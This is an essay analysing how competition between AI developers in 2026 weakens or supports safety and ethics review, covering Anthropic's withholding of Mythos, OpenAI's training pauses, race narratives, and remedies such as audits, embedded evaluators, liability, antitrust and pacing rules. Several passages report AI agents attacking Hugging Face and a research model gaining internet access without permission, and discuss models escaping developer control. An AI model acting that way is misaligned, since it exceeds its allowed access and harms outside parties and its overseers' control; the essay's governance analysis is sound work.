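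Anthropic was already being cautious before it decided to withhold the model. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use an early version widely. Anthropic also states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so its own rules would not have stopped the release. The decision therefore shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it.

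The restraint was partial and fairly short. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations. The public got models of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal wiki mythos.one. The general version, Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking that Anthropic relaxed only for vetted users.

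OpenAI paused training twice. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training resumed without a live internet connection. If a developer releases a new model every four months, an 11-day pause takes up about 9% of the cycle. The August pause did not prevent OpenAI from launching GPT-6 Astra in early September.

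### What made holding back possible

Both companies were at or near the front when they held back. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic was several months ahead in the spring. When OpenAI paused in September, it had already launched Astra and had a stronger model in reserve. This fits the simplest race model, in which a leader has room to be more careful, but it doesn't show whether a company that was behind would also hold back.

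They also had specific evidence of danger. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, a much weaker model. OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do and waited as a general precaution, whereas Anthropic could name the operating systems and browsers its model could break into. OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed actual incidents. Bias in a hiring tool rarely produces an incident this dramatic, so restraint prompted by such evidence helps safety teams more than ethics teams.

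Waiting can also benefit a company. Anthropic planned to charge its partners several times the usual price of a model for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out, and announcing that a product is too powerful to sell openly is good publicity. The decision also won approval from Simon Willison, an independent software developer, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

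Public attention and legal risk probably mattered more to OpenAI. Its agents had attacked another company, the news was public, and a second escape would have been much harder to defend. California did not sue until November, after both pauses had ended, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, though OpenAI may have expected to be sued. Anthropic could also have expected lawsuits if it released a tool for breaking into most of the world's software, but it did not give this as a reason.

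Some people inside AI companies blame the race between them and do not think voluntary restraint will be enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, was leaving Anthropic because he believed that it and OpenAI were racing each other to build systems they might not be able to control.

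Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote in Axios that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Audits required of every developer would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, so if competition were its only reason for weak review, it should have welcomed them. Its opposition suggests that it also wanted to avoid the cost or the scrutiny, although a company can have better reasons for objecting to the details of a bill.

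### Can competition reward safety?

In Amodei's "race to the top", rivals copy a company's precautions to avoid losing customers and recruits to it. Once they all have the same precautions, the first company needs a new one to stand out.

Several events in the industry look like this. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Claude gained users when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI soon tightened its own contract. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking functions some months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

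Each of these cases has plausible causes other than competition. Governments had also asked developers for safety frameworks, critics had attacked OpenAI's contract, and officials had taken a close interest in models that could hack. Amodei's best evidence is that rivals became interested in a practice after losing recruits over it, but this is his own account.

Some evidence does support competition as the cause. Stable Diffusion drew attention away from OpenAI's image generator by offering fewer limits. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that accepted broader terms, including xAI, which had failed the AI Safety Index. Coxon's departure can support either side. It shows that some staff care enough about safety to leave, but the company he left had the highest grade in the index.

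Frimpong argues that companies save money through weak review but lose more later through fines, withdrawn products and lost trust. If that is right, careless companies should eventually lose out to more careful competitors. However, the study does not measure these losses, and they may come long after the managers who chose weak review have left.

A race to the top can work only for precautions that outsiders can see and care about. A bank, for example, can tell whether a model's release is restricted, and it cares because it wants protection from hackers. It can't easily tell whether the testers had one week or four, and it may not mind much if the model treats job applicants unfairly. Competition may therefore encourage published frameworks and good security while continuing to weaken slow, unseen reviews of harm to other people.

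### Does talk of a race create one?

Belief in a rivalry might weaken ethical review even if the rival isn't racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished real rivalry from belief in one and warned that either could encourage companies and states to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration. Their paper dates from November 2017, a few months after China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

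Other writers soon took up the idea. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that a race makes precautions less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, argued that the perception of a race would cause a rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that this rush, rather than falling behind, was the real danger to each country. Chatham House (2023), a British institute, worried that governments might keep their ethical principles but come to value them only as a way of getting ahead.

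In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that the supposed race between the United States and China for decisive superiority was largely a fiction, and a dangerous one because people who act on it can make it true. A year later he and several colleagues traced who had promoted the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of those colleagues, gives examples:

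- In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
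- In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests before release would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the White House's AI plan, and used it to support every proposal.

Companies have cited competition to oppose unrelated rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI did so to oppose restrictions on copyrighted material, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the same argument in campaigns against antitrust and privacy law. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Since each company uses competition to argue for the policy that suits it, the argument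 is probably an excuse at least some of the time.

A company's selfish reason for making this argument does not make it false. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who believes China is racing to build AGI, points out that China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of AGI in 2023. The sceptic replies that China's earlier AI "megaproject" had spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

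There is less evidence that talk of a race has created one than that companies use such talk in lobbying. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This suggests how talk of a race could help create one, but it is a single second-hand remark. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several of the main works on the subject, so they don't independently confirm one another. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reached a similar view separately in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

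In early September 2026, Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese wouldn't. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused for 11 days. This shows that a pause was more feasible than he suggested, although a short halt at one company doesn't refute a claim about national policy.

In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that the race to AGI was real but "being run between U.S. companies", which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. Their argument casts doubt on the idea that a Chinese sprint to AGI weakened ethical review, but rivalry between companies could still have done so.

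It also gives a reason to consider the audience when someone blames a competitor. OpenAI had something to gain when it cited competition from China to the White House. Montgomery was speaking privately to Microsoft employees who were about to lose their team, so he wasn't lobbying for looser rules, though he may have wanted to shift the blame to his superiors.

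## Ways to protect review from competition

Legislators, companies and campaigners have proposed several remedies, each of which deals with a different failure. One is to make review compulsory. If a company has to complete a review, it matters less whether competition is its real reason for wanting to skip it or only an excuse.

| Failure | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders shorten tests to keep up with a rival | Testing that every developer must finish before release | Partly law in the EU and China, proposed in the United States |
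| Outside testers get too little time and access | Evaluators with guaranteed access | Proposed in the United States, voluntary at Anthropic |
| Reviewers can only advise | Stop authority and a direct line to the board | Voluntary |
| Staff fear punishment for speaking | Whistleblower protection | Law in California, for some staff |
| Outsiders bear the harm | Liability | Existing law, with an ambitious new case pending |
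| No company will slow down alone | Safety agreements between rivals | Some are legally risky, and companies want an exemption |
| No company will slow down alone | A compulsory waiting period | Proposed, with a shorter voluntary trial at Anthropic |

### The same wait for every developer

In the earlier example, a month-long review of Heron cost its developer $56 million, mostly because a rival launched first and took some of its customers. If the law required the rival to spend a month on review too, the delay would cost Heron's developer only $10 million, which is less than the $30 million the review would save.

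The main American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act's prospects may improve now that the Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, have won back Congress.

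Required audits would make users wait longer for useful products. They would also cost small developers proportionally more, though the bill's tiers partly address this cost. An audit requirement gives testers no extra time unless the law sets a minimum period, which companies may come to treat as the maximum. Because the bill concentrates on catastrophic risk, a biased hiring tool could still reach the market without an outside check.

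### Evaluators who don't depend on goodwill

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. This access would let outside testing start early, as some evaluators want.

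Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Like a company's own embedded reviewers, outsiders who work beside the engineers every day may come to share the engineers' views. They also learn trade secrets, which gives the company a reason to control what they publish. OpenAI's power to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a law would have to protect the evaluators' right to publish as well as their access.

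Competition can also weaken outside review if companies choose their own auditors. Suppose ten auditors each have an independent 90% chance of rejecting Heron. If the law assigned one of them, Heron would have a 10% chance of passing. If the company could consult all ten and hire the most lenient, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Licensing, common standards and assignment by a regulator would all reduce this problem. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that auditors need records made at the time of each decision, and that oversight begins too late without those records and true independence.

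### Reviewers who answer to the board

A company could require approval from its head of review before each release, and let only the board appoint, pay or dismiss that person. The chief executive could appeal to the board, which would have to record its reasons if it overruled the reviewer. American law already protects financial auditors in a similar way. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors at each listed company has had to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor.

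No American law gives AI reviewers this protection. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a launch, and Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve certain Risk Reports, but both companies set up these arrangements themselves. The remedy costs little and can cover ethics teams as easily as safety teams. However, directors answer to investors and can lose their seats, as OpenAI directors did after they removed Sam Altman in 2023. The remedy therefore protects reviewers better from a product manager than from a board that wants to beat its competitors.

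### Protection for staff who speak up

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom a report accuses.

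This gives the "Right to Warn" signatories part of what they asked for in 2024, but it does not protect employees who go to the press. It might not have helped Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. An ethics reviewer who reports bias would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would protect AI workers, including contractors.

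### Liability and the nonprofits' lawsuit

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a financial reason to find risks before they cause harm. Amodei wants any federal AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company couldn't escape a claim just by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

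That warning appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which took over xAI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit challenges frontier development itself, unlike California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns one company's conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

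A court order against all five companies would mean that none had to fear stopping while the other four continued, though DeepSeek and Alibaba would remain free to continue. The nonprofits' case is difficult because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and because a judge would have to find that developing a technology is unlawful when Congress has not banned it.

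The complaint relies heavily on executives' warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". If such statements become a legal liability, executives may stop making them, and the public would lose some of its best evidence about what developers believe.

### What rivals may agree on now

Two months earlier, four consumers had sued four of the same developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They seek an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, sets out the sequence of events behind the claim:

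1. Amodei's September essay called for common limits on the pace of AI progress and said that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law.
2. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption.
3. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs cite no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that the companies made and confirmed the agreement in public. The public statements show that the companies were talking, but a court would still have to decide whether they agreed to anything specific.

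Good intentions do not fully protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements between rivals. No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between frontier developers, so the current risks in the table are estimates based on these general rules.

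| Agreement | Legal risk |
| --- | --- |
| Warning one another about a jailbreak or security flaw | Low, if the companies exchange no commercial plans |
| Designing common tests through a standards body | Fairly low, if each company still makes its own release decisions |
| Releasing no model until it has had four weeks of testing | Significant, because the agreement delays products |
| Fixing launch dates or limiting how fast models improve | High, whatever the motive |

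AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned whether companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions are sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators supported the idea and tried to add an exemption to defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

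Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and one pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many favoured official guidance instead, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

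Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and warnings about security flaws. It offers less protection for an agreement to slow down, because a business review letter does not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. Only Congress could reliably prevent such suits, and an exemption broad enough to do that would also be easier to abuse.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back work between countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" AI development that is itself automated. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their premise was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, even though AI that automates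 AI research might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories the day after publication. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Saachi Jain and Summer Yue, who hold the senior safety posts at OpenAI and Meta, also signed. Almost nobody from xAI did. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google's AI operations had signed, according to an early count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

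Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is useful evidence because people at competing companies publicly agreed that competition prevents them from slowing down. However, that premise also gives each company an excuse to carry on in the meantime.

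Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the companies want a neutral, government-backed body to verify any slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement understated the danger. Mowshowitz thought the statement was deliberately vague, and that this was worthwhile because stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

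### Anthropic's leaked bill

Amodei moved from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one in September. The following month, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only in a narrow set of cases:

- The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
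- It is foreseeable and imminent.
- It could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The Commerce Department persuades a federal court of all this.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of allowing the release. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act includes standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

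Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and it would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim credited it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

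Anthropic had reason to want a court involved because the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June without explaining the danger in detail. But a judge can protect a company from arbitrary officials without the draft bill's high threshold for blocking a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the passage on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He explained that the draft put months-old proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas about pacing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

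### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators get access much like an employee's.
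4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. Government paces the frontier, for instance by blocking models whose abilities have outgrown their safety and security.

This outline is much stronger than the leaked draft. It replaces self-certified evaluators with licensed ones, lets the government use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as releases, and leaves states free to go further in most areas. But Congress has not yet received it as a bill, and the text a company circulates to legislators is better evidence of what the company will accept than an essay by its chief executive.

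The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. If Heron were much more capable than earlier models and finished training on 1 March, a 60-day wait would stop its developer from using it to improve the next frontier model until 30 April. Engineers could still use older models for that work. Reviewers would get two months with Heron before it could speed up work on its replacement, and no competitor subject to the rule could gain by skipping review.

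*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's 14-day voluntary version would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

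Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose a good part of its lead while barely slowing the industry, which is the problem that a common rule is supposed to solve.

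### Objections and replies

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting AI companies police themselves in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown could preserve the leader's position by giving challengers less chance to catch up. Europe's chief competition official has argued that competition reduces AI risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

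Rules can target the largest developers without burdening small ones, which partly answers this objection. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block his own company's models, which would be an odd request if the company only wanted protection from rivals. But who benefits depends on the details of the rules, and the leaked draft is a good reason not to let one company write them.

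Another objection is that a delay would help developers abroad. If American companies were six months ahead, as in the earlier example, and Chinese companies did not slow down, a delay of three and a half to five months would shrink the lead to between one and two and a half months. Amodei replies that the United States can take reasonable precautions and protect its lead by tightening controls on advanced chips. Lifland doubts that this would provide enough time. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

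Any such agreement would need verification. Inside an American company, embedded evaluators could examine records of how staff use a new model, though they would have to distinguish permitted safety research from work that also makes the next model more capable. Deciding whether a model is safe enough for work to proceed is harder still, and Lifland expects disputes over those decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but inspectors would need access to both American and Chinese data centres, and neither government has agreed to let them in.
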